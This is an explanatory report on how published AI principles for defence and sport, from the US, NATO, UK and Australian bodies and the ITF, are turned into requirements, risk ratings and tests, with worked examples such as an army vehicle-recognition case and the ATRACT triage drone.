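# Principles for trustworthy AI in high-stakes settings such as defence and sport

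## What the principle sets for defence and sport say

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in imagery and video, manage supplies and help commanders decide what to attack. Sports bodies use it to judge whether a tennis ball landed in, check for offside in football and estimate an athlete's risk of injury. In both fields the systems work fast, a mistake can do someone serious harm, and the losing side tends to dispute the result. Several of the organisations responsible have therefore published short lists of principles for their AI. A principle is a short general statement of what a system or its owner should achieve, such as "reliable" or "responsible". Hardly anyone objects to these words, but it is hard to apply them to a particular system or to judge whether someone else has done so.

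Most of the lists include "reliable". The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) commits the US military to "explicit, well-defined uses" for its AI and to testing the safety, security and effectiveness of each capability within those uses throughout its life. The department did not specify an acceptable failure rate or a test. If one contractor's recognition system missed one vehicle in ten and another's missed one in a thousand, both contractors could truthfully say that they had defined the use and tested within it.

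The International Tennis Federation (ITF) started with an equally loose requirement. *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), its procedures for approving technology that decides whether a ball landed in or out, states that a reliable system "must continue to function without fault or breakdown for extended periods". An appendix makes this testable by setting figures, including an average of at least 80 hours of operation between breakdowns.

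The ITF calls the two levels "System Principles" and "System Requirements", a distinction that is also useful outside tennis. A requirement is a specific statement, derived from a principle, that a given system must satisfy. A criterion is the measurable threshold for meeting the requirement. Here "reliable" is the principle, that breakdowns be rare is the requirement, and 80 hours is the criterion. Some of the federation's requirements have no number. For instance, a system must not detract from spectators' enjoyment, and the authorising body decides at its own discretion whether it does.

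Once there is a criterion, somebody has to show that the system meets it in conditions like those of real use. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system. The evidence consists of test results and fault logs, and the argument connects them to the intended use. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British armed forces' rulebook on the subject, requires that confidence in a system be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it" and that the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. The ministry expressly declined to provide a scale of dependability, so each British team has to find its own equivalent of the 80 hours.

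"Reliable" also means different things in different lists. The ITF treats accuracy as a separate principle, so a line-calling machine that ran for a month without breaking down but got every close call wrong would satisfy its sentence on reliability and fail on accuracy. However, the ITF's detailed requirements also count wrong calls under reliability. The Pentagon's "reliable" covers safety, security and effectiveness.

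### Where the lists came from

Tennis was first by many years. In November 2003 the ITF and the two professional tours, the WTA and the ATP, produced a protocol for evaluating line-calling systems. Auto-Ref was the first product evaluated under it, during US Open qualifying in August 2004. An older ITF text had five principles: accurate, precise, reliable, practical and suitable. "Precise" meant giving the same result for repeated measurements of the same impact. The current version has four principles because the federation merged precision into accuracy by asking that a system "repeatedly" identify the true point of impact.

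The US military's five principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel that spent 15 months consulting AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the public. The Department of Defense adopted them for combat and non-combat uses on 21 February 2020, according to a later department memorandum. In January 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning (Department of War, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by Congress's auditors, the GAO, still described the department's "Responsible AI" approach as putting the five principles into practice. It also reported 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026. The principles' one sentence on reliability has to cover all of them, whereas the ITF wrote its own for a single kind of machine.

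NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, drawn from its members' existing approaches and offered as a baseline, and noted that some members already had national lists. Britain's Ministry of Defence developed its five principles in 2022 with a government technology-policy team. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the same programme included an ethics advisory panel to scrutinise the ministry from outside. The 2024 rulebook made the principles binding on defence projects that include AI, though its cover note calls much of the content an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

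The academic set most often placed beside these is *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, by Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021). Two of them worked at the British defence ministry's own laboratory, and the group wrote the paper partly to correct the American list. Despite its broad title, the paper covers back-office support and cyber operations, and leaves weapons and the identification of targets to later work. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025) noted this restriction in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper from a German sensor manufacturer and a Fraunhofer research institute, but still drew on the principles for three uses of their own. In one, an AI assistant helps an operator to identify an eligible target.

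For sport more broadly, the Australian Sports Commission's *AI ethics principles for sport* sets out five principles. The commission and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adapted them from the country's eight national AI ethics principles. The commission's wider guide on AI draws partly on interviews across sport, government and the technology industry.

### Six lists under common headings

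Safety, trust, acceptance, responsibility and transparency are convenient headings for comparing the lists, but no organisation appears to have published principles for defence and sport under exactly these five names. An Australian defence project comes closest. "Responsibility" and "Trust" are both headings in *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study of Athena AI, a military system that categorises people and objects. "Acceptance" occasionally appears in civilian work, such as *Never trust, always verify* (2022), as an addition that some researchers have proposed to the usual principles.

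The table sorts the six lists by their own wording. It has no column for trust or acceptance, because none of the six includes either as a principle.

| List | Safety | Responsibility | Transparency | Outside these headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Reliable; governable | Responsible | Traceable | Equitable |
| NATO | Reliability; governability | Responsibility and accountability | Explainability and traceability | Lawfulness; bias mitigation |
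| Ministry of Defence | Reliability; harm mitigation | Responsibility | Understanding | Human-centricity; bias mitigation |
| Taddeo and colleagues | Reliable AI systems; overridable uses | Human moral responsibility; meaningful human control | Just and transparent systems and processes | Justified uses |
| Australian Sports Commission | Security only | Accountability and oversight | Transparency and explainability | Fairness and inclusivity; privacy; equitable access |
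| ITF | Accurate; reliable; suitable | None | None | Practical |

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. The Pentagon's definition of "governable" is mostly about engineering, though the principle could also sit under responsibility because it concerns control. The definition covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's wording is similar but adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". Under the British principle on reliability, systems should be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Under a companion principle, the people in charge must reduce the risk of unexpected bias or harm, including when a system learns or moves to a new task. For the ITF, a suitable system works across the full range of conditions in which people play tennis and does not endanger the players.

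The defence lists all leave responsibility with people, but some are more specific than others. The British ministry wants responsibility "clearly established", with defined means of human control throughout a system's life. NATO promises "clear human responsibility". The American department changed its board's draft, which Taddeo and colleagues quote, in ways that a reader comparing only the five adjectives would miss. In the draft, human beings were to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text adds a duty of care and drops the outcomes. The draft also called for steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, whereas the adopted text calls for steps to "minimize" unintended bias and does not mention harm.

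Under the Australian sports list, final decisions "must always rest with accountable humans", especially where they affect an athlete's wellbeing, selection or discipline. This goes further than any of the military lists. Live line calling is hard to reconcile with this requirement, because the machine announces "out" by itself, almost at once. The ITF approves such systems to replace line umpires, with a chair umpire monitoring the equipment. Neither body's principles make clear whether monitoring amounts to a final human decision.

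Defence and sport differ on who transparency is for. The Pentagon's version requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The British text also refers to "relevant individuals", so both are concerned with insiders. When AI feeds into team selection or injury prediction, the Australian Sports Commission gives athletes, and the parents of young athletes, the right to understand it. Taddeo and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns how a system reached its output, from traceability, which concerns the record of who built, trained and used it. The word "transparency" tends to blur the two. They criticise the American board for relying on traceability, which helps to reconstruct an error afterwards but does little to reveal one in time.

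These principles depend heavily on the word "appropriate". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, objected in 2020 that the word is "open to a lot of interpretations" (The Washington Times, 2020) and worried that the American principles were partly ethics-washing. Taddeo and colleagues made the same complaint about "appropriate" judgement. NATO nonetheless used the word three times in 2021, for judgement, understanding and human-machine interaction. One argument for the word is that a list covering both payroll software and missile defence can hardly set one level of human judgement for everything. That argument only works if somebody later writes down what is appropriate for each system.

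### Properties, arrangements and attitudes

The five headings name different kinds of things, and treating them alike causes much confusion. Safety and transparency can be properties of a system, and an engineer can change the software, or the records kept about it, and measure the difference. Responsibility is an arrangement among people, so a software update can't create it. Trust and acceptance are attitudes, so they can be high even when the system doesn't justify them.

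In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) distinguish trustworthiness from trust. Trustworthiness means the properties of a system and its owner that would justify relying on the system. They argue that the people who design, deploy and run a system matter as much as the system itself, so the definition includes its owner. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not that is justified. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it is unsafe, and too little leads them to leave a good tool unused. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the case at hand.

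"Increase trust" is therefore a poor instruction to give a project team, because the team can follow it without changing the system. Duenser and Douglas mention that an attractive, comforting interface can make people feel better about a technology. NATO expects hostile actors to stir up public distrust of military AI, and plans to use "strategic communications" against them where appropriate. Those communications may be entirely honest, but they are meant to change opinion, and their success would not be evidence that any system had improved.

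More transparency is usually proposed as a way to build trust in AI, but the evidence for it is mixed. Duenser and Douglas classified 172 papers that discussed trust in AI, and 108 of them linked it to transparency or explainability, often assuming that openness builds trust. The experimental results in these papers did not establish when transparency builds trust, and in some cases it lowered trust. Lower trust can be appropriate, such as when an explanation reveals that a system is weak and users then rely on it less.

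NATO's documents mostly treat trust and trustworthiness separately. Its plan for autonomous systems describes the six principles as a baseline "to assure trustworthiness", and separately lists the hope that the public will trust the alliance to use such systems responsibly. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) includes "Building Trust" among the aims of the board that oversees the principles, but trust is not itself one of the principles. The Athena AI case study uses "Trust" as a heading, but mostly in the calibrated sense, since the developers altered the system's training so that operators would know how much to trust its output. Trust has a similarly minor place in civilian guidelines. A 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, summarised in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), ranked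 the principles in such guidelines by how common they were, and trust came eighth, well behind transparency, fairness and responsibility.

Acceptance is the willingness of users and affected people to have a system used and to abide by its results. Acceptance and trust do not always occur together. A tennis player may be sure that the machine got a call wrong and still play on. Duenser and Douglas point out that employees sometimes use technology from a company they distrust because their job requires it, so heavy use of a system proves neither trust nor acceptance. The ITF's procedures list the characteristics a system needs "to be acceptable for use", by which the federation means acceptable to the authorising body. Camera testing cannot show whether players accept the system.

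### What each list leaves out

Privacy is a named principle only in the Australian sports list, where it covers video, body measurements and emotional states inferred from wearable sensors. This reflects a common concern in writing about sport. *Ethical implications of artificial intelligence in sport*, a review of 25 studies, found that 22 discussed privacy, 15 fairness, 13 transparency and only 8 accountability. The American military acknowledges privacy and civil liberties in its wider policy, but not in its five principles. Only the Australian list includes equal access, warning of a gap between well-funded elite programmes and community clubs. The ITF has addressed the same problem without making it a principle. It certifies systems at gold, silver and bronze levels, with the lower two for tournaments with smaller budgets, and says in ESPN's *ITF introduces tiered system to expand electronic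 line calling* that the principles are the same at every level. The thresholds differ, however, so systems at tournaments with smaller budgets are held to a weaker standard of reliability.

Only NATO lists lawfulness as a separate principle, citing human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The US Department of Defense presented its five principles as an addition to the Constitution, the law of war and existing treaties, all of which still apply. The British ministry likewise treats legal compliance as part of the framework around its five. The American and NATO lists explicitly include the ability to switch a system off. Taddeo and colleagues ask for the broader power to override the decision to use AI. The Australian sports principles require human monitoring but do not mention shutdown.

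Perhaps the oddest gap is that Australia's version for sport has no heading for "reliability and safety" or "contestability" (the ability to challenge a result), though both are among the country's national principles. The ITF's list is nearly the reverse, with three principles on whether the machine works and none on fairness, privacy or who is accountable for mistakes. A tennis official would need both documents to cover both kinds of principle.

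Fairness is a contested principle in defence. The American board avoided the word, reasoning that the military does not want a fair fight, and said that its systems should be "appropriately biased" towards hitting enemy combatants. Taddeo and colleagues rightly reply that war has its own rules of just conduct. They also say that the board considered unfairness only towards the department's own staff, which seems too strong, since the board also called for as little harm as possible to civilians in the passage they quote. They do establish that "equitable" means something different in a targeting system than in recruitment software, and that the department's single sentence covers both.

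### Why compare defence with sport

A tennis tournament produces thousands of bounces, most of them much like those of the day before. For each test shot, an examiner can film the line with a high-speed camera and compare the machine's answer with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, measured separately. Measuring this takes some care even in tennis, because the ball flattens and slides during a contact of less than a hundredth of a second, and its mark can be larger or smaller than the true area of contact. Still, examiners can obtain the correct answer and repeat the test.

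Defence often lacks these conditions. Taddeo and colleagues give the example of an agency that has a few minutes to decide whether a missile launch is a threat. Such events are rare and no two are quite alike, so nobody can replay one repeatedly to see how often the software is right. An enemy also has good reason to make the next event differ from the test, and NATO expects states and other groups to exploit defects in its AI. Under the British rulebook, teams that buy a civilian robot for military use are to work out how the conditions it will now face differ from its operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which it is designed and tested to work. Secrecy also limits who can check the work. Taddeo and colleagues accept that scrutiny of defence suppliers may have to be private, but ask that independent bodies carry it out and answer to the public for their assessment.

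The comparison is useful because the two fields have similar principles but very different means of testing systems against them. Sport shows what it takes to turn a principle into a pass-or-fail test when a system's output can be checked against the truth, and defence shows how much of that testing is still possible when it can't.

The two situations do not divide neatly between defence and sport, though. The ITF also faces adversaries of a sort, and requires protection against players or spectators who might trigger a false call. Plenty of military AI handles logistics and office work, where events repeat and someone can check the answers. Some answers in sport are as hard to check as any in defence. Conventus Law describes athletes who felt fully fit but had to sit out because an AI model had given them a high injury-risk score. If an athlete does not play, nobody finds out whether the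 injury would have happened. Similarly, a commander who holds fire on a system's advice may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

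## Defining the use and rating its risk

An analyst can use recognition software to sort through old drone footage, and an artillery crew can use the same software to decide where to fire. How reliable the software needs to be depends on the use, so anyone applying a list of principles has to start by defining that use in writing. A usable definition covers what the system does, where it works, who uses it, whom it affects and how much it does without a person's approval.

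JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook, gives detailed instructions for defining an AI system's use and rating its risk. According to its cover note, whether a system complies with the ethical principles depends on how it does something, not on what it does. Many critics of military AI would reject this claim, but it is why the ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

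### Whether some uses are wrong however well they work

The claim has some merit. A list that permitted or banned "target recognition" would treat two systems alike even if one had years of test results and an operator with time to check its output, and the other had neither.

Some objections to military AI concern the use itself. Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would, because this denies the victim's dignity. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics, suggested public perceptions of autonomous weapons and human dignity as a future topic. Taddeo and colleagues include "justified uses" among their principles, which therefore require a justification for a system's purpose as well as its design.

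The ministry concedes that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of being delivered responsibly, but thinks this unlikely. It expects developers to modify a system until there is meaningful human control, meaning enough human involvement to direct the system's effects and answer for them. But such a modification changes what the system does. For example, a weapon that chooses and attacks people by itself becomes one that proposes targets to a soldier. The ministry has then ruled out the original use, even if it describes the result as a better way to deliver the same concept. The disagreement is over intermediate cases, such as a weapon whose commander sets the area and the time while the machine picks the individuals. Such a weapon could count as having what the ministry calls "context-appropriate human involvement", but the dignity objection would still rule it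 out.

The ministry's guidance also sorts systems by function. It gives special attention to AI in weapons, and the ministry keeps a library of past cases for project teams. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a set of training cards for defence developers, the library shows which ethical concerns go with particular military functions. A system's function evidently helps to predict what will go wrong with it. The ministry's claim makes sense as a refusal to approve or condemn a system by its label, but it does not establish that every use can be made acceptable. The rulebook also forbids some applications of AI because the evidence is weak. Teams must not adopt a system if vague requirements, complexity or unpredictable behaviour make it too risky to assure.

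### Drawing the boundary

Suppose the British Army wants to buy commercial traffic-monitoring software that finds and classifies vehicles in drone video. The Army wants it to mark military vehicles for an operator, who can pass their location to an artillery unit.

The team must first state the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers designed and tested the system. For the traffic software these might be daylight, clear weather, paved roads and a flying height of 100 metres. The Ministry of Defence tells teams not to expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, and warns that nobody can guarantee it will be free from error even inside it. Teams must therefore limit what the system can do, for example by area or by time. The Army's version might stop marking vehicles after dark or beyond a mapped boundary.

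The ministry calls the gap between a civilian robot's domain and its new military conditions the "military delta", and requires the team to test how far performance drops there. The same test makes sense for the traffic software. Its delta would include mud, smoke and woodland. It would also include deception, since people rarely try to hide lorries from traffic cameras. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) ask more generally what engineers must add, test or harden before civilian technology is fit for use against an adversary.

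A military AI system's risk rating can become outdated overnight. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes civilian domains as mostly static, because regulators and operators plan changes in advance, while military domains shift with the enemy's tactics. For example, if an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation during the night, a recognition model on a fighter aircraft may start to miss them, and its developers have to retrain it before the next mission. The agency accepts that there may be no time to repeat the whole development and approval process, and says that new approaches are needed. Until these exist, a commander may have to choose between the old model, which has good evidence from before the change, and an updated one with little evidence that it works in current conditions.

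Next, the Ministry of Defence requires the team to identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, including the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on each group. In the invented case, the list would include the operator, the artillery crew, enemy soldiers, friendly troops in similar vehicles, and civilians driving tractors or ambulances. The ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones, so a lawful attack on an enemy vehicle would not by itself count as a failure. The team should still show that the benefit of using AI outweighs the wider damage, considering access to food, cultural heritage and the environment as well as injury.

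Finally, the team must repeat the impact analysis for each level of autonomy. The Army's software might have three modes:

- It marks vehicles in recorded video, and an analyst has hours to check them.
- It marks vehicles in live video, and an operator has about a minute to decide.
- It sends each location to the artillery unless an operator objects within ten seconds.

All three modes could use the same recognition model and make the same mistakes, but the chance that a person catches a mistake in time would be very different. A single analysis of "the system" would hide this difference.

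### Who has to approve it

Once the team has defined the use, it rates the ethical risk by considering the impact and likelihood of each possible harm. The overall rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Approval under JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Department-wide oversight, for example by the committee that approves investments |
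| Moderate or minor | The command or organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

A project with a high ethical risk can therefore reach ministers even if its budget is too small to require it. According to the minutes of the ethics panel, the ministry's toolkit has two stages. A team first does a quick triage with tools such as a five-question template. If the risk scores medium or higher, the team should consult experts and the people concerned, and the highest scores need more senior approval. The published part of JSP 936 contains no formula for combining impact with likelihood and no figure for what counts as likely, so two careful teams could rate the same system differently.

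A more serious difficulty is whether the team should rate inherent or residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. The Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on residual risk.

In the invented case, suppose the team expects the software to see 1,000 civilian vehicles during an operation and to mark 20 of them as military. Without controls, the artillery would receive all 20 as targets, so the team rates the inherent risk as critical. It then assumes that operators will catch 19 of the 20 mistakes, so it rates the residual risk as major, and a committee can approve the project. But nobody has yet tested operators at this task. If tired operators with a minute to decide catch only half the mistakes, 10 civilian vehicles get through. The team would probably have rated that risk as severe,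 which would have sent the decision one level above the committee.

It makes sense to look at residual risk because controls are supposed to reduce risk, and the person who accepts a risk should know how much will be left. Almost anything connected to a weapon also has a high inherent risk, and if ministers had to approve all of it, they would have little time for each case. As safeguards, the rulebook requires teams to demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk, reassess when a project changes materially, and withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. But the first rating comes at the outset, when there is the least evidence about the controls.

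The European Defence Agency proposes a better order, in which developers first choose a control for each risk and a way to measure whether it works. Testers take that measurement before the military accepts the system, and the people responsible decide whether to accept the residual risk only after the measurement. For the Army, that would mean timing operators on realistic video and counting the mistakes they missed. Until then, it would be sensible for the inherent rating to determine who approves anything beyond a trial.

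JSP 936 also singles out two kinds of use for special attention: AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force such as firing a weapon, and novel or contentious applications. The sentence on referring such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit is ambiguous. It may cover all of them, or only those whose risk is high enough for the top of the department. On the narrower reading, a weapon-related project with an optimistic rating could avoid referral, so the assumption about operators could keep the Army's software away from the policy unit as well. The published text also does not define kinetic effects, so the team could argue that software which only marks vehicles has none.

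In practice, most decisions are made at lower levels. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises reports from the senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the department, says that organisations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level" to balance speed against safeguards. Novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need sign-off at very senior levels, including from ministers. Buying has also become faster. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the ministry opened a three-month route for software and AI contracts in April 2026; contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. The shorter process is welcome for many purchases, but it leaves less time to test controls before signing.

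Tennis's line-calling procedures set weaker reliability thresholds for lower classes of system, and the ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) ties each class to a level of event, from bronze for national competitions to gold for the Grand Slams and other elite events. Everyone knows what level a tournament is, so a supplier cannot get into an easier class by promising that its operators will be careful. The method is crude, since a wrong call at a national event can matter a great deal to the player who loses the point. But it bases the requirements on the stakes, so nobody has to guess how well the controls will work.

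### Models with no fixed use

General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots and office assistants, fit this procedure badly. The Army's software takes in video and marks vehicles, so its team can list the conditions that matter, such as daylight and clear weather. A language model accepts almost any text and can draft a job advert, summarise an intelligence report or suggest a plan of attack, so the equivalent conditions are hard to identify.

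The Ministry of Defence regulates AI according to how it is used. Language models in human resources applications and AI in decision-support tools fall under JSP 936. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are exempt as long as the material they produce carries little risk, although users remain responsible for checking it. The same model can therefore be exempt for one task and regulated for another. An officer who uses it to tidy up meeting notes and then to compare courses of action for a commander has probably moved from an exempt use to a regulated one, without installing anything new. The ministry may not notice the change. In response to a freedom of information request, it disclosed that it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

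Updates are a further problem because the supplier often controls them. JSP 936 requires new tests after an update, covering both old and new behaviour, but a buyer can run them only if it knows the model has changed. The British government's risk guidance, CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, warns that with AI there is no "final version" to validate against. Teams must also document the origin of all training data, and it is hard to see how a buyer could do this for a commercial model trained on much of the internet. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as the ministry's own. If a team cannot comply, JSP 936 lets it adapt the requirements, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. Teams buying commercial models will probably have to do this often.

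Suppliers may also set limits on how their AI is used. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how these limits can conflict with operational need. Even if the ministry has approved a definition of the use, it is of little help if the supplier's terms forbid that use.

Defence bodies had not settled on a method by late 2026. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency recommended developing a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models for mission planning, threat analysis and decision support, including checks for false or misleading output. That October, the Ministry of Defence described turning its policy into guidance for specific uses as "an ongoing task". Its Defence AI Centre has since produced a handbook for practitioners, but the law firm Burges Salmon found that the content on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

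The US Department of Defense reports its AI by use case, which the GAO defines as a specific scenario in which AI is employed. This suits general-purpose models better than counting products, because one model can appear in many entries. The cases the auditors examined included agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. A use case on a register still needs controls. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of how the department buys software, found that suitable controls often existed in policy but were missing from the guidance that programmes follow. Officials who did not know what to ask for tended to rely on the contractor's approach or on local expertise.

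A more promising idea comes from research on robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers make a limited claim about each deployment, naming the model version, the tasks, the tools it can use, the operating conditions, who has authority over it and which changes would require new tests. For a language model, such a claim might read: "This version, without internet access, may summarise supply requests in English for headquarters staff, who check each summary against the original." A new version, an added tool or a different type of document would suspend the approval until somebody had repeated the tests. This would work only if the software blocked other requests and the supplier kept the old version running during retesting.

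## Turning a principle into written requirements

Once a team has defined the use and rated its risk, it has to decide what the system must do. Engineers cannot build directly from a principle such as "human-centric", so somebody first has to derive requirements and criteria from it.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, which is based on research sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence, that defence organisations have tended to neglect turning principles into requirements. They compare ethical principles to constitutional ones. People can agree on both in general, but applying them to a case creates tensions that the principles alone cannot resolve. Official guidance often just turns the principle into a question. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asks project teams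 "have you clearly defined tasks?" but gives no criteria for a clear definition, so a team can answer yes without meeting any set standard.

The British toolkit goes further. *The UK's AI Principles* says a team works through a one-page sheet of main requirements for each principle, after the initial questions and the list of people affected. However, another training card, *Supporting Resources*, says the toolkit is not available to the general public, so outsiders cannot judge how specific those requirements are.

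Before writing requirements, it can help to translate each abstract principle into the human values that matter in the particular field, as *An ethical framework for the design, development, implementation* proposes for drones in public healthcare. In battlefield medicine, for instance, "human-centric" might become "a casualty should not suffer because nobody could correct a wrong assessment". A requirement is much easier to write from that sentence than from the original word.

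### Five choices and what they cost

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the literature on governing AI and identified five choices that shape a team's requirements. Each choice affects who gets protection and from what.

A team has to apply the principles again at each stage of the system's lifecycle, so it needs a model of that lifecycle. If the model has only three stages, such as design, development and deployment, the team may overlook risks within a stage, for example when people label the training data. If it has thirty, the team must apply the principles thirty times, and a change in how people build AI can soon make the stages obsolete. Allies also need stages that correspond, because when one country lends a system to another, the borrower will want to know which ethical checks the lender made and when.

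The team next decides which stakeholders, meaning users and other people affected, take part, and how. In a consultation, the team hears stakeholders' views and then does the ethical analysis itself. This is manageable, but stakeholders have no say in the conclusion. Letting them help reach it gives the result more legitimacy, but takes longer and becomes unwieldy as the group grows. Participants must also know enough about the system to discuss it, which is difficult if the system is secret. Blanchard and colleagues also ask whether outsiders who help write the requirements share the blame when something goes wrong, an awkward question that the literature has mostly ignored.

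Accountability can serve four goals: making people comply with the rules, making them report what they did, examining their conduct, and imposing consequences. The choice of tool depends on the goal. An audit before deployment can hold developers to the principles but does less for transparency. An assessment published after deployment informs the public and gives critics something to challenge, but it does less to secure compliance, and the system may already have hurt someone.

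A team planning an audit must decide how to assess the system and who should do it. Numerical measures help to predict how a system will behave, but teams may start working towards the number, and a single score can hide a conflict between two principles. Qualitative review can pick up such conflicts, though reviewers may disagree. Internal auditors usually have better access to information, while external auditors are more impartial but may lack the clearance to see what they need.

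A team can be open about the system itself or, through traceability, about how it was developed. Blanchard and colleagues consider traceability more important for putting principles into practice, because it lets a reviewer check whether the developers' decisions followed those principles. Traceability requires extensive record-keeping, and either kind of openness can expose sensitive information.

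They leave most of these decisions to each organisation and say that the answers should be stricter for a weapon than for software that orders uniforms. That is reasonable, but it means a project team cannot take its requirements directly from their article either.

### ATRACT's checklist

The developers of ATRACT, a British research project on battlefield triage, published their attempt to turn principles into written requirements. Edge Hill University led the project, which ran from April 2023 to April 2026. It aimed to help medics who cannot easily move between casualties decide whom to treat first, within the "platinum ten minutes" after injury. A drone films the soldiers while a sensor on a chest strap records heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Software combines the footage and sensor readings to suggest how badly each soldier is hurt, and the medic decides what to do.

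Peter Lee, the applied ethicist on the project, had already suggested legal and ethical checklists for practitioners at a meeting of the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel, according to the minutes (Ministry of Defence, 2022). At the same meeting, Mariarosaria Taddeo, a co-author of the article on the five choices, warned against being too prescriptive and preferred a method with guidance on trade-offs.

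*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, starts from the ministry's five principles and adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). For each principle, developers tick "Partial", "Yes", "No" or "N/A" on a summary sheet and write a longer account for auditors. A "Yes" means the team has completed the section, not that the system has passed a test.

The checklist divides human-centricity, for example, into human autonomy, human rights and environmental sustainability, with several items under each. One item under autonomy is the "ability to appeal AI-generated information by repeating the triage process" and updating the casualty's status. The table shows the extent to which a tester could check this item and six others.

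| Item under human-centricity | Could a system fail it in a test? |
|---|---|
| A user can challenge a result by repeating triage | Yes. A tester disputes a result and watches whether the status changes |
| The drone has no autonomous weapon mode | Yes, by inspecting the hardware and software |
| The team has defined levels of autonomy and decided whether users can switch between them | Yes, by checking the documents and trying the switch |
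| Operators and casualties understand that AI is involved | Partly. A tester can question operators, but not an unconscious casualty |
| Operators have meaningful control and final oversight | Not until somebody writes down what counts as meaningful |
| The drone improves medics' skills | Not as written. It would take a comparison of medics with and without the drone |
| The team considers and minimises environmental impact | Hardly. A note that the team considered it would probably be enough |

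The item on repeating triage is among the best of these, but a poor system could still satisfy it by rerunning the software on the same video and readings, which would normally give the same answer, so the medic would learn nothing new. A stricter requirement, with invented figures, might be: "When a medic disputes a result, the system must collect new video and sensor readings and show a new result within 30 seconds, in at least 95 of 100 trials. Until then it must mark the old result as disputed." A tester could fail the system on any part of this. The team would need a separate criterion for how often the second result must be right.

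The items under reliability have a similar weakness. Developers must record false positives and false negatives, but the checklist sets no limit on either. A system that classed half of the severely wounded as lightly hurt would satisfy that item as long as developers recorded the errors. Other items call for "user-friendly" outputs and a data sample of "appropriate" size. The checklist does require the team to use field tests to establish what counts as success, failure and error. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do not present it as final, and they describe *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* as a position paper written during development. Gaps are reasonable at that stage, provided that somebody fills them before a medic relies on the drone.

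The published tests are still a long way from that point. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) flew a drone over healthy cadets who acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking and then collapsing. The cadets also crawled and ran as if uninjured. The two best versions of the software identified 85.7% of the actions correctly, including all the limping, collapsing, crawling and running, but one misclassified arm injuries as collapses and the other misclassified head injuries as arm injuries.

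Nearly all the accuracy figures in the paper are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the test set was very small. If it contained seven clips, 85.7% means six correct answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. The sensor data are also partly artificial. Collecting readings from wounded soldiers ethically is hard, so the team used intensive-care records to adjust the cadets' vital signs, treating an arm injury as bleeding and a collapse as cardiac arrest. For the team's own lightweight model, this raised accuracy from 71.4% to 85.7%, which on seven clips would be one more correct answer.

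Ahmad and colleagues accept that the system is still limited for battlefield use and leave its integration with medics' decisions to future work. They report no trial in which a medic disputed a result and repeated the triage.

### Athena AI and the Kainos workshops

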